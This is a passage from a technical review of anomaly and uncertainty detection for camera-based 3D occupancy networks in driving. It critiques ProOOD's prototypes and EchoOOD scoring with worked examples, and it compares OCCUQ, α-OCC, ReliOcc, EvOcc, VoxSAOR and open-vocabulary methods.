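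It is also unclear how the gate works after training. The variance and the voxel count both depend on correct labels, which a car on the road does not have, yet the paper applies the gate to EchoOOD too. An implementation might save the gate's last state, but if the final training batch had no bicycles, the bicycle prototype would be switched off permanently. Printing the list of classes whose prototypes are active at test time would show whether this had happened.

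### Filling in hidden voxels

The imputation module works on voxels that the camera cannot see but that a small extra output head considers probably occupied. For a hidden voxel with feature vector x, it weights each prototype by its distance and adds the weighted average to x:

aₖ = exp(−‖x − pₖ‖² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − pⱼ‖² / τ)

x ← x + α Σₖ aₖpₖ

The temperature τ sets how strongly the nearest prototype dominates. The factor α starts at 0.2, and training adjusts it. The module should add features typical of vehicles to the far side of a parked van, whereas a purely geometric method might fill in a plausible shape but assign it the wrong class.

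The module helps less with the far side of an unknown object. Suppose there are only two prototypes, car and fence, and τ is 1. A voxel at squared distances of 1 and 2 from them gets weights of 73% and 27%. A voxel at squared distances of 9 and 10 gets the same weights, though it resembles neither class. The weights depend only on the differences between the squared distances, so the module mixes known-class features into the hidden side of an object however strange the object is. This could make EchoOOD score the object as more normal.

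### Mining for rare classes

The tail-mining module searches for voxels that may belong to a rare class. It computes the cosine similarity sₖ between each voxel's feature vector and each prototype. A voxel qualifies if its similarity to at least one tail class exceeds 0.3 and the gap between its two highest similarities, over all classes, exceeds 0.1. The module limits the share of voxels it selects to the tail classes' share of the dataset, about 2% in SemanticKITTI.

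The module then adds a mixture of tail prototypes to each selected voxel:

x ← x + ψ(Σₖ wₖpₖ)

The sum covers only the tail classes, the weights wₖ are a softmax of the voxel's similarities to them, and ψ is a small trained network. An extra output head, trained with a cross-entropy loss, labels the selected voxels. This gives the network additional training on the voxels where it might confuse a rare class with something else.

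As written, the selection rule also admits voxels that clearly belong to a common class. A voxel with a similarity of 0.9 to car and 0.5 to bicycle meets both conditions, so the module would add tail features to it. The network can learn to ignore these features during training because the voxel has the correct label "car", but an anomaly has no such label. A garbage bag with a similarity of 0.45 to bicycle and 0.30 to car also meets both conditions, and the module would make its features more like those of a bicycle. Zhang and colleagues argue that better features for rare classes reduce this kind of confusion overall, but the module could also reinforce it for individual objects.

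Training also includes a contrastive loss, which pulls each occupied voxel towards the prototype of its true class y and away from the others:

L = −log [exp(s_y / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)]

This τ is a separate temperature. With two classes, similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is 98.2% and the loss is small. At a temperature of 1, the fraction is only 59.9%, so training keeps widening the gap between the similarities. The loss should make each known class a tighter cluster, which would lower the anomaly scores of ordinary voxels. It doesn't directly keep anomalies away from the clusters, because the training data contains no labelled anomalies.

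Zhang and colleagues added these parts to SGN one at a time and measured the labelling of known classes on the SemanticKITTI validation set:

| Network | IoU (%) | mIoU (%) | Tail mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGN | 43.60 | 14.55 | 4.07 |
| With contrastive loss | 43.69 | 14.63 | 4.44 |
| With imputation as well | 44.09 | 14.76 | 4.58 |
| With tail mining as well | 44.02 | 14.97 | 4.89 |

The steps are small compared with the effect of changing the settings. Lowering the required gap between similarities from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces tail mIoU from 4.89% to 4.25%, which is worse than leaving out tail mining. A β of 0.01 gives 4.32%, and a β of 0.2 gives 4.36%. The paper does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of a 0.3-point step is due to chance. It also has no version of this table for anomaly detection, so it is unclear whether tail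 mining helps or hurts there.

### EchoOOD's three scores

EchoOOD computes three scores for every voxel that the network marks as occupied. Each is 1 minus a cosine similarity, so zero means a perfect match:

- The local logit score compares the voxel's logits with the mean logits of its predicted class in the current scene, as OccOoD's score does for objects.
- The local prototype score compares the voxel's features with the mean features of its predicted class in the current scene.
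- The global prototype score compares the voxel's features with the prototype from training.

The local prototype includes only voxels whose highest class probability exceeds the second highest by a minimum margin. This filter removes uncertain voxels but keeps voxels that the network confidently misclassifies, which are the main problem with anomalies.

Suppose a voxel on a box has the feature vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the label "motorcycle". The global motorcycle prototype is (1, 0, 0), the local one is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the local logit score is 0.10. All three vectors have length 1, so their cosines are simple dot products:

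global prototype score = 1 − (0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 0) = 0.40

local prototype score = 1 − (0.6 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.6) = 0.04

EchoOOD takes the maximum of the three scores, which is 0.40 before any rescaling. The local prototype is of little use here because it points in almost the same direction as the box's feature vector. That would happen if about 68% of the voxels labelled "motorcycle" in the scene lay on the box and the rest lay on a real motorcycle with the feature vector (1, 0, 0). If all of them lay on the box, the local prototype score would fall to zero. The global score would still be 0.40, because the box was not in the training data and so does not affect the stored prototype.

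The local scores can also raise the out-of-distribution score of a real motorcycle. In the same scene, the motorcycle has a global score of zero but a local score of 0.20, because the box has shifted the local prototype away from it. Taking the maximum of the two scores gives the motorcycle 0.20. The box still ranks higher, but a threshold of 0.15 would flag both.

Taking the maximum of the three scores catches anomalies that only one of them detects, but it also lets in false alarms from all three. If each score wrongly exceeded a threshold on 1% of normal voxels, and these errors were independent, the maximum would exceed it on 2.97%. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure. The paper does not report results for each score alone or for their average, so the choice of the maximum is supported only by reasoning and by the performance of the complete method.

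### How much the training and the score each add

The results on VAA-KITTI make it possible to separate part of the effect of retraining from that of the new score:

| Network | Anomaly score | AuPRC_r at 0.8 m (%) | At 1.0 m (%) | At 1.2 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGN | OccOoD's score | 8.22 | 14.45 | 22.93 |
| SGN with ProOOD's training | OccOoD's score | 14.47 | 20.96 | 29.65 |
| SGN with ProOOD's training | EchoOOD | 27.86 | 43.55 | 62.65 |

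At 0.8 m, retraining adds 6.25 points and EchoOOD another 13.39, for a total of 19.64. The abstract and the CVPR record both give the improvement as 19.34 points. No pair of baseline and ProOOD results in the table differs by that amount (with VoxDet, the gain at 0.8 m is 17.38), so 19.34 is probably a mistake, though one too small to matter in practice.

The radius makes a much larger difference. EchoOOD's contribution grows from 13.39 points at 0.8 m to 33.00 at 1.2 m, while retraining's contribution stays between 6 and 7. Many of the voxels that EchoOOD scores highly may therefore lie beside the anomaly and count as correct only because the tolerance is wider.

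Zhang and colleagues did not publish a result for EchoOOD on the original SGN. An engineer could get one by running a trained SGN once over the training scenes, averaging each class's features, and using the averages as the global prototypes. If most of the 13-point gain remained, an existing network could benefit without retraining. Otherwise, EchoOOD would depend on the tighter clusters that the contrastive loss is meant to produce.

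### Results on the three test sets

ProOOD raises AuPRC_r on all three test sets, but by widely varying amounts. In the table, the original networks use OccOoD's score and the ProOOD versions use EchoOOD.

| Test set | Network | AuPRC_r at 0.8 m (%) | At 1.2 m (%) | AuROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | SGN | 8.22 | 22.93 | 60.51 |
| VAA-KITTI | SGN with ProOOD | 27.86 | 62.65 | 64.31 |
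| VAA-KITTI | VoxDet | 4.57 | 14.02 | 59.52 |
| VAA-KITTI | VoxDet with ProOOD | 21.95 | 56.49 | 60.99 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | SGN | 13.27 | 52.99 | 47.27 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | SGN with ProOOD | 14.56 | 57.50 | 46.91 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | VoxDet | 11.79 | 48.49 | 50.76 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | VoxDet with ProOOD | 12.75 | 50.08 | 47.24 |
| VAA-STU | SGN | 2.91 | 11.32 | 64.51 |
| VAA-STU | SGN with ProOOD | 7.98 | 24.21 | 62.11 |
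| VAA-STU | VoxDet | 1.45 | 5.89 | 59.52 |
| VAA-STU | VoxDet with ProOOD | 2.74 | 8.82 | 55.11 |

SGN's score at 0.8 m more than triples on VAA-KITTI but rises by only 1.29 points on VAA-KITTI-360, which contains objects painted by the same method. The gain may be smaller on VAA-KITTI-360 because the network marks most of its anomalous voxels as empty, as an AuROC below 50% suggests. EchoOOD gives every voxel marked empty the lowest score in the scene, so a better comparison with prototypes cannot raise that voxel's score.

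The gain on VAA-STU matters most because its anomalies are real. With SGN, the score at 0.8 m rises from 2.91% to 7.98%, which is a clear relative improvement but still low. With VoxDet, ProOOD reaches 2.74%, slightly below OccOoD's 3.05% without prototypes. The test set comes from only two drives, so a few objects could account for much of the difference.

AuROC falls on VAA-STU and VAA-KITTI-360 for both networks. On VAA-KITTI it rises to 64.31% with SGN, but plain energy on the same retrained network reaches 66.69%. However, energy's AuPRC_r at 0.8 m is only 6.80%. EchoOOD is evidently much better than energy at ranking some anomalous voxels near the top, but no better at ordering the voxels as a whole.

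Most of the rise in AuROC on VAA-KITTI comes from retraining, since the retrained SGN already reaches 64.20% with OccOoD's score. Retraining may make the network mark more of each anomaly as occupied. If a tenth of normal voxels are predicted occupied, and the scores don't separate anomalous from normal voxels among those predicted occupied, the rise in AuROC from 60.51% to 64.20% implies that the occupied share of anomalous voxels rises from 31% to 38%. One of the paper's pictures fits this explanation, as SGN leaves only a few scattered voxels of a piece of clothing, while ProOOD recovers its shape and gives it a higher anomaly score.

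### Better rare classes and better detection

The abstract also reports a 24.8% improvement on tail classes. This is the relative gain for SGN on the SemanticKITTI test set, where tail mIoU rises from 3.48% to 4.35%, or 0.87 points. Traffic signs account for more than a third of that gain, as their IoU rises from 4.4% to 8.0%. Bicycle IoU rises from 0.4% to 1.3% and motorcycle IoU from 0.3% to 0.9%, so the network still labels both very poorly. With VoxDet, tail mIoU rises by only 0.17 points, and the results for bicycles and motorcycles get worse.

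Calibration improves by a similarly modest amount. On VAA-KITTI, SGN's expected calibration error falls from 57.49 to 53.91 for tail classes and from 51.10 to 47.28 for class labels overall. The retrained network is slightly less overconfident, but its probabilities are still far too inaccurate to use as estimates of how often it is right.

Zhang and colleagues call anomaly detection and the learning of rare classes "inherently coupled". SGN improves on both after retraining, which supports this claim, but the comparison between SGN and VoxDet does not. On VAA-KITTI, VoxDet has a higher tail mIoU than SGN (3.33% against 2.20%) but a lower AuPRC_r, and this remains true after both are trained with ProOOD.

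Newer calibration figures also fit the claim poorly. *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a calibration error of 0.163 for VoxDet and 0.231 for SGN on ordinary SemanticKITTI scenes. VoxDet is better calibrated than SGN on familiar scenes and better at rare classes, but worse at finding anomalies. ProOOD's training may help for another reason, such as tighter feature clusters. Measuring AuPRC_r after adding each module separately would show which part of the training is responsible.

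### The cost in speed and memory

ProOOD needs little extra computation and memory to run. It adds 0.28 million parameters to SGN's 28.16 million, and most of the added parameters are in the extra output head that predicts occupancy. The number of operations per frame rises by 11%, and speed falls from 7.6 to 7.0 frames per second, or about 11 milliseconds more per frame. Memory use grows from 5.16 to 5.30 GB.

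VoxDet already has suitable extra heads, so ProOOD adds only 0.01 million parameters to it and reduces its speed from 5.0 to 4.9 frames per second. The larger burden is retraining the network and repeating any validation that the original had passed.

### Rescaling the scores within each scene

EchoOOD does not use the three raw scores directly. Before taking the maximum, it stretches each of them to run from 0 to 1 within the current scene:

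s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

This can change which score is largest. Suppose that in the scene with the box, the local logit score ranges from 0 to 0.12, the global prototype score from 0 to 0.80 and the local prototype score from 0 to 0.40. The box's raw scores of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.04 become 0.83, 0.50 and 0.10, so the maximum now comes from the logits instead of the global prototype.

More seriously, every scene has voxels at the top of the scale, even scenes without anomalies. On an ordinary street, the worst match might be the edge of a parked car with a raw score of 0.08. The car's edge then gets a final score of 1 because no other voxel has a higher raw score for this component. On another street, a mattress with a raw score of 0.40 also gets a 1, and an identical car edge beside it gets only 0.20 from the same component.

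Any threshold below 1 therefore flags at least one voxel in every frame where the raw scores vary, even on an empty road. Requiring several neighbouring voxels to exceed the threshold would remove isolated alarms, but scores would still not be comparable between scenes. A single extreme voxel can also hide an anomaly. If noise somewhere in the scene had a raw score of 1.2, the mattress's score would drop from 1 to 0.33.

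The published tests are poorly suited to revealing this because they contain so many anomalies that the highest-scoring voxel has a fair chance of lying on one. On a normal drive, that voxel would almost always be a false alarm. The same concern applies to OccOoD if it rescales its scores separately for each scene.

*DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar benchmark, uses a procedure closer to what a vehicle needs. It sets one threshold on validation data, keeps it fixed for the test data and relabels every point that scores above it as an outlier. This works only if a given score, such as 0.7, means the same thing in every scene.

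EchoOOD could meet that condition with a small change. It would store the minimum and maximum of each raw score from normal validation drives and use them to scale the scores in every later scene. An unusual voxel could then score above 1, and a quiet street could have no high scores. Stored percentiles would be safer than the extremes, which depend on single voxels. Either change would alter the ranking of voxels, so the published AuPRC_r values would no longer apply and the tests would need to be rerun.

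### Objects that never reach the score

EchoOOD can only assess what the occupancy network puts in the grid. In the paper's failure cases, it misses small or distant anomalies and wrongly flags hidden background.

Coarse internal grids make small objects harder to detect. ProOOD's version of VoxDet lifts image features into a grid of 128 by 128 by 16 cells, each 0.4 m wide. A box 0.6 m on a side has the volume of only 3.4 cells, so a small error in position can leave it sharing every cell with road or air.

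Zhang and colleagues suggest higher-resolution image encoders, a module that refines individual objects, and a loss that penalises mistakes on small objects more heavily. However, the extra penalty could push uncertain voxels towards rare labels, much as class weights do.

ProOOD also depends on depth estimates from an external model. The anomaly tests use SPI, which estimates depth from a single camera. For known classes, the choice of depth model has a modest effect. In an earlier version of the OccOoD paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced stereo depth with SPI, and SGN's mIoU on SemanticKITTI fell from 14.06% to 13.68%. The effect could be larger for anomalies, since depth estimates may also be less accurate for unfamiliar objects, but ProOOD has no comparable test for them. Zhang and colleagues propose training the depth model together with the occupancy network to reduce depth errors.

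### Follow-up work and replication

The most informative follow-up is VoxSAOR, published in November 2026 by an overlapping team at Hunan University. It also aims to make occupancy networks more reliable. During training, it disturbs the voxel features with noise typical of each class, so that several output heads learn to give stable labels. In use, it averages the heads' probabilities. Duan and colleagues tested its calibration and its performance on known classes, but not on anomalies.

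Their results for the unmodified networks are a useful check on ProOOD. All values in this table are tail mIoU on the SemanticKITTI validation set:

| Network | Original, ProOOD paper (%) | With ProOOD (%) | Original, VoxSAOR paper (%) | With VoxSAOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGN | 4.07 | 4.89 | 4.07 | 4.19 |
| CGFormer | 4.18 | 4.62 | 6.22 | 6.84 |
| VoxDet | 7.44 | 8.46 | 8.47 | 9.04 |

Both papers start from the same SGN baseline, and ProOOD improves it more. For VoxDet and CGFormer, the baselines in the ProOOD paper are weaker than those in the later paper. The later paper's unmodified VoxDet matches VoxDet with ProOOD, and its unmodified CGFormer is well ahead of CGFormer with ProOOD.

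Trucks account for 1.6 of the 2.0 points between the two CGFormer baselines, with an IoU of 1.50% in the ProOOD paper and 19.44% in the VoxSAOR paper. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results for trucks fluctuate. For VoxDet, they had to use a smaller batch on each graphics card than the original setup, which may have lowered the baseline's score. A fair comparison would add ProOOD to the stronger versions of both networks.

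None of this directly concerns anomaly detection. No other group appears to have published a replication of EchoOOD's results. Outsiders had little to work with at first, since in early April 2026 Zhang and colleagues' code repository for ProOOD held only one commit and a readme containing just the paper's title. The anomaly results also omit CGFormer, although its confident mistakes are part of the argument for a method like ProOOD.

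## Other ways to estimate what the network does not know

A network's prediction for a voxel can be uncertain because the data is ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. From 60 m away, for example, a bicyclist and a motorcyclist may cover the same few pixels, and more training examples would not help distinguish them. A prediction can also be uncertain because nothing like the object appeared in the training data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

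An anomaly detector needs to estimate what the network does not know. Softmax entropy measures ambiguity fairly well on familiar input but is a poor measure of how familiar the input is. In an invented example, a network describes each voxel with one number. Car voxels cluster around −2 and motorcycle voxels around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common.

| Feature value | Probability of "motorcycle" | Density of the training data |
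|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 0.000000003 |

The voxel at 0 has the highest entropy, although the network has seen plenty of similar data. The voxel at 8 has the highest softmax confidence, and only the density shows that it resembles nothing in the training data.

### Density as a measure of familiarity

Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025), in *OCCUQ*, applied this idea to SurroundOcc, an occupancy network that uses six cameras. They replaced the part of the network that labels voxels, called its head, with small layers joined by skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Training includes spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can magnify differences between its inputs. The aim is for distances between feature vectors to reflect distances between inputs:

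C_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ C_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) is the feature vector for input x, d is a distance, and C_L and C_U are positive constants. The upper limit stops trivial changes in an image from moving the features far. The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart. Without it, a network could give a box the same features as a motorcycle, and no density estimate could separate them.

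Spectral normalisation enforces only the upper limit, and only in the new head. For the rest of the network, Heidrich and colleagues assume that the lower limit holds because SurroundOcc already has skip connections. This assumption might fail when the network makes confident mistakes on anomalies.

After training, one pass over the training scenes collects up to 200 million feature vectors per class. The method then fits one Gaussian distribution to each class and adds them up:

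q(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

The feature vector z has 32 components, and πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the weight, mean and covariance matrix of class k. A low q(z) means the voxel is unfamiliar. The means and covariances for 17 classes take only 17 · (32 + 32²) = 17,952 numbers. The covariance records how widely a class varies in each direction, which ProOOD's prototypes leave out because they store only a mean.

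"Empty" is one of the 17 classes and has its own Gaussian, so the score can flag an object that the network marks as empty, which OccOoD and EchoOOD cannot do.

### Tests with corrupted camera images

Heidrich and colleagues had no driving dataset with voxel labels for OOD input, so they tested whether the score could distinguish normal camera images from corrupted ones. They used five corruptions, including fog, snow and missing cameras, at three levels of severity. They averaged the uncertainty over all voxels in each scene.

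The OCCUQ paper compares its method with two common ways to estimate what a network does not know. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times and randomly switches off some of its units each time. In both cases, disagreement between the predictions suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

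| Method | AuROC, whole scene (%) | FPR95, whole scene (%) | AuROC, front camera only (%) | Time per frame (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCCUQ | 80.17 | 56.39 | 57.81 | 0.45 | 7.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 69.58 | 74.89 | 55.26 | 2.11 | 35.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 68.46 | 76.64 | 54.26 | 1.26 | 21.3 |
| Dropout, five passes | 63.03 | 87.44 | 51.21 | 2.11 | 7.1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.42 | 87.71 | 50.22 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
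| Entropy | 54.12 | 95.06 | 50.01 | 0.42 | 7.1 |

OCCUQ clearly beats the ensembles on whole scenes and adds 0.03 seconds to the original network's time. The ensemble of five needs about five times as much time and memory, but it labels known classes slightly better, with an mIoU of 22.1% compared with OCCUQ's 21.0%.

The comparison may understate what ensembles can do, because Heidrich and colleagues scored them by the entropy of their average prediction. That entropy has two parts:

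H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

Here pₘ is the prediction of network m, p̄ is the average of all M predictions, and I measures how much they disagree. If two networks both give a voxel 50% car and 50% motorcycle, H(p̄) is 0.69 and I is zero. If one is certain of car and the other of motorcycle, H(p̄) is still 0.69, but I is also 0.69. The value of I alone would be a better test of missing knowledge.

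OCCUQ's result may be slightly optimistic, because Heidrich and colleagues chose the design of the head by its OOD performance and reported the AuROC of the best design. A three-layer head reached 75.8% with skip connections and 77.0% without them, which is still better than the ensembles. A five-layer head without skip connections reached only 67.4%.

When only the front camera is corrupted, OCCUQ's AuROC falls to 57.81%, and catching 95% of the corrupted cases means wrongly flagging 93.60% of the normal ones. Averaging over a whole scene can turn a small change in each voxel into a clear signal, but a small object would barely change the average. The grid has 640,000 voxels, each 0.5 m wide, and a box 0.6 m on a side has the volume of fewer than two of them.

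The front-camera result suggests that local detection may be unreliable, but it does not measure how well density would detect a mattress. A foggy image still shows cars and roads, whereas a mattress may look unlike any known class. Running OCCUQ on VAA-KITTI would test this more directly, but would first require fitting the method to a network trained on SemanticKITTI.

### Rare objects also look unfamiliar

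In its example scenes, OCCUQ assigns high uncertainty to traffic cones and rare signs at a construction site, and to distant motorcyclists. Heidrich and colleagues note that this fits the definition of missing knowledge, since the network saw few such objects in training. But a motorcyclist is a known object, so flagging one as an anomaly would be a false alarm.

The class weights πₖ could make this worse. If they follow class frequency and a class is 500 times rarer than road, the log density at the centre of its cluster is 6.2 lower than at the centre of the road cluster, even if both clusters have the same shape. Equal weights would remove this penalty.

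The detector could also compare each voxel with real examples of its predicted class. For example, it could flag a voxel labelled "bicycle" only if its density is lower than that of 99% of real bicycle voxels. This should reduce false alarms on bicycles, but it would make a garbage bag labelled "bicycle" harder to catch, because the density of real bicycle voxels varies widely.

### Carrying depth errors into the grid

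*α-OCC* starts with a more specific source of uncertainty, the distance estimated for each pixel. Su adds an output to the depth network that predicts the standard deviation σ of its error and leaves the rest of the depth network unchanged. For a true depth d and an estimate d̂, the training loss is

L = (d − d̂)² / (2σ²) + log σ

A small σ makes the loss high if the error is large, and the logarithm discourages a large σ everywhere. For a group of similar pixels, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error.

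The method then spreads each pixel's probability along its line of sight. Suppose the estimated depth is 10 m and σ is 0.2 m. The voxel between 9.9 and 10.1 m gets 38% of the probability, and the voxels just in front of and behind it get 24% each. If σ is 1 m, the middle voxel gets only 8%. Where several lines of sight cross the same voxel, the method adds their contributions and caps the total at 1. A small additional network extracts features from the depths and their standard deviations to help with labelling.

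On SemanticKITTI, this raised the IoU of VoxFormer, a camera-based network, from 44.02% to 45.85% and its mIoU from 12.35% to 13.36%. Speed fell by 20%, from 8.85 to 7.08 frames per second.

Better handling of depth could help place an unknown object correctly. But the depth network learns to predict σ from errors on familiar scenes, so it could misjudge the distance to an unfamiliar object and still predict a small σ.

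### Sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

The second part of α-OCC uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single label with a set of possible labels. The basic version needs a calibration set of labelled examples the network did not see in training. For each example, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct class.

Suppose there are 99 calibration voxels and the user accepts an error rate α of 10%. The method sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new voxel contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. The guarantee is

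P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the correct label of the new voxel X and C(X) is its set. The reason is simple. If the new voxel comes from the same distribution as the calibration voxels, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest.

This average can hide poor results for rare classes. A set that always contains "empty" would be correct for more than 90% of SemanticKITTI voxels. A variant therefore sets a separate threshold for each class, so the guarantee holds for people as well as roads.

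Su's version is hierarchical: it first decides whether a voxel is occupied and then chooses possible labels for the occupied ones. Its occupancy score is

s = p₁ log(p₁ / ε) + Σₖ₌₂ pₖ log pₖ

where p₁ is the probability of "empty", the sum covers all the other classes, and ε is a small constant. A voxel counts as occupied if its score is below the threshold for at least one chosen rare class, such as person.

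For example, take ε = 0.001 and two voxels that are each 60% likely to be empty. If the other 40% all goes to one class, the score is 3.47. If it is spread evenly over four classes, the score is 2.92. With a threshold of 3.2, the method marks only the second voxel as occupied, although "empty" is the most likely label for both. This could recover some anomalies if the network gives their voxels a substantial probability of being occupied but splits it among several classes.

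The two stages combine as

1 − α = (1 − α_o)(1 − α_s)

where α_o is the allowed error rate for occupancy and α_s the rate for labels. If at least 90% of person voxels pass the first stage and at least 90% of those have "person" in their set, the overall guarantee is 81%.

The guarantees in the experiments are much weaker. Su sets the target error rate for each class slightly below the network's existing one. In the paper's example, a network with a 90% error rate on people gets a target of 81%, which guarantees only that the set includes "person" for at least 19% of person voxels.

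The reported 45% improvement in occupied recall for people is relative too. Recall rises from 20.69% to about 30%, so the network still marks roughly 70% of person voxels as empty.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee doesn't cover unknown objects, because it requires new voxels to come from the same distribution as the calibration voxels. The network may give a mattress, for example, probabilities unlike any in the calibration set. No set of known classes could include the mattress's correct label, even with perfect calibration. A guarantee that the mattress will be predicted as occupied would at least be meaningful, but it would require calibration data that represents such objects.

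Ordinary driving can also break the assumption. Su randomly split the SemanticKITTI validation data into 30% for calibration and 70% for testing. All of it comes from one drive, so many test frames have close neighbours in the calibration set. The same thresholds might perform worse in another city or in snow. Su's KITTI-360 experiments are a stronger test because the calibration and test data come from separate drives.

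In the published α-OCC algorithm, a voxel that fails the occupancy stage gets an empty set, which means free space. A voxel that passes this stage but matches no class also gets an empty set, though it could be part of an unknown object. Using α-OCC for anomaly detection therefore requires storing the occupancy decision separately. Even then, a box that the network confidently labels "motorcycle" would usually get a set containing just "motorcycle" and would not be flagged.

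### Modelling ambiguous data

ReliOcc, EvOcc and VoxSAOR mainly model ambiguous data or missing measurements. They could make an occupancy network more reliable, but their reported results don't cover detection of unknown objects.

*Reliable and Calibrated Semantic Occupancy Prediction by Hybrid Uncertainty Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReliOcc, which predicts an uncertainty for each voxel. During training, it adds random noise to the logits in proportion to this uncertainty. It also mixes the features of pairs of voxels and learns which of the two is less certain. After training, the network runs as before.

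With SGN, ReliOcc reduced the calibration error for class labels from 5.69% to 3.75%, while mIoU stayed almost the same. It also made confidence better at identifying wrong labels, raising the prediction rejection ratio from 44.72% to 50.72%. This ratio is 100% if every error has lower confidence than every correct label and zero if confidence is uninformative. Monte Carlo dropout with 40 passes hardly changed the ratio and increased the calibration error to 6.02%.

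ReliOcc kept its lower calibration error in simulated fog, rain and strong sunlight and when camera frames were missing. Wang and colleagues did not test it on unknown objects. An uncertainty estimate learned from mistakes on known classes might be higher for an unknown object such as a mattress, but the training does not ensure this.

*EvOcc* (Kälble, Wirges and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence theory to build better training labels from noisy lidar measurements. Evidence theory can assign belief to "free", "occupied" and "unknown", so it can distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

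Suppose one laser pulse appears to pass through a voxel and another appears to hit something in it. The first measurement is treated as 60% belief in "free" and the second as 60% belief in "occupied", with the remaining 40% of each assigned to "unknown". Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine evidence, gives 37.5% each to "free" and "occupied" and 25% to "unknown". A voxel that no pulse reached would remain 100% "unknown". An ordinary occupancy probability could be 50% for both voxels.

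EvOcc combines these labels with a new training loss. It improved label accuracy by at least 15.8% and the trained network's accuracy by at least 5.5%, measured by mIoU along simulated sensor rays. Both results concern known classes. "Unknown" here refers to missing measurements, not unfamiliar objects. A box in plain view can have strong evidence of being occupied but fit none of the known classes.

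Networks that learn to predict evidence may help with OOD detection. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* compares uncertainty methods on three datasets and finds these networks promising. Its benchmark includes OOD input, but it scores pixels on a flat map, so the result may not carry over to voxels.

VoxSAOR bases its training noise on how features change where an object meets its surroundings. For each class, Duan and colleagues pair voxels near these boundaries with the nearest voxels well inside a region of the same class, then use the feature differences within each pair to determine the noise.

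The standard version of VoxSAOR has two output heads, and the second adds only 0.22 million parameters to VoxDet. VoxSAOR raised mIoU on the SemanticKITTI validation set by 0.24 to 0.71 points across three networks. Its effect on calibration varied more. Calibration error fell from 0.221 to 0.197 for CGFormer but only from 0.2309 to 0.2301 for SGN.

VoxSAOR could make anomaly detection worse. It trains the network to keep the same label when features change, while OCCUQ relies on unfamiliar input producing clearly different features. The added noise is only 1% or 2% of the measured differences, so any effect may be small. Measuring AuPRC_r before and after VoxSAOR training would show whether detection gets worse.

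### Naming the object instead of flagging it

Another approach, open-vocabulary occupancy prediction, attempts to name the unfamiliar object. Systems such as POP-3D and LangOcc give each voxel features that software can compare with the features of a word or phrase. A user can add "mattress" to the list of object names without retraining the network, and a name gives the planner more information than a general warning that an object is unfamiliar.

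Zhang and colleagues object that this approach does not solve OOD detection, because nobody can foresee every anomalous object. Suppose a mattress voxel has similarities of 0.31 to "mattress", 0.20 to "car" and 0.18 to "road". The system labels the voxel correctly if "mattress" is on its list of names, but otherwise it chooses "car". Unless it can also reject every name, it will mislabel any object missing from the list, just as an ordinary occupancy network does with its shorter list.

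The objection is convincing for objects that nobody thought to list, but weaker for common debris. A list of several hundred words could include mattresses, ladders, tyres and most animals. A general term such as "obstacle" might catch some of the rest, though an unusual object could have low similarity to it. Naming an object also doesn't help if the network marks the space it occupies as empty.

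Neither side has strong evidence from voxels. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons on VAA-KITTI include no open-vocabulary system, so their objection rests on reasoning. On the other side, VoxSAOR uses labels from an open-vocabulary image model to filter its training examples. Removing this filter lowers mIoU from 19.19% to 18.27%, which suggests such labels can be useful in 3D, but the experiment covers only known classes.

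A fair test would fix the word list before anyone looked at the anomalies. It would then measure recall separately for listed and unlisted objects, and count false alarms on ordinary roads. Giving the system the names of VAA-KITTI's 26 anomaly categories would test whether it can recognise those objects, but not whether it can detect unanticipated ones.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can detect or estimate | Retraining needed | Run-time cost | Kind of test |
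|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc scores, including OccOoD's | Unusual or uncertain logits | None | Very small | Painted and real unknown objects |
| ProOOD with EchoOOD | Features or logits unlike those of the predicted class | Yes | 11 ms more per frame with SGN | Painted and real unknown objects |
| OCCUQ | Features unlike the training data | Yes, with a new head | 0.03 s more per frame | Corrupted camera images |
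| Deep ensemble of five | Disagreement between networks | Yes, five networks | About five times the time and memory | Corrupted camera images |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | Disagreement between passes | Only if the network lacks dropout | About five times the time | Corrupted camera images |
| α-OCC | Depth errors and sets of possible known labels | Yes for depth; calibration data for label sets | 20% fewer frames per second | Known classes |
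| ReliOcc | Voxels likely to have a wrong label | Yes, or a small add-on for a trained network | None if trained with the network | Known classes, including simulated bad weather |
| EvOcc | Unobserved space and conflicting measurements | Yes, with new labels | Probably small | Known classes |
| VoxSAOR | More stable labels for ambiguous voxels | Yes | One extra output head | Known classes |
| Open-vocabulary occupancy | Objects that match a word on the list | Yes, to link voxels with text | Depends on the system | Not included in the VAA-KITTI comparisons |

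## Detecting unknown objects in lidar data

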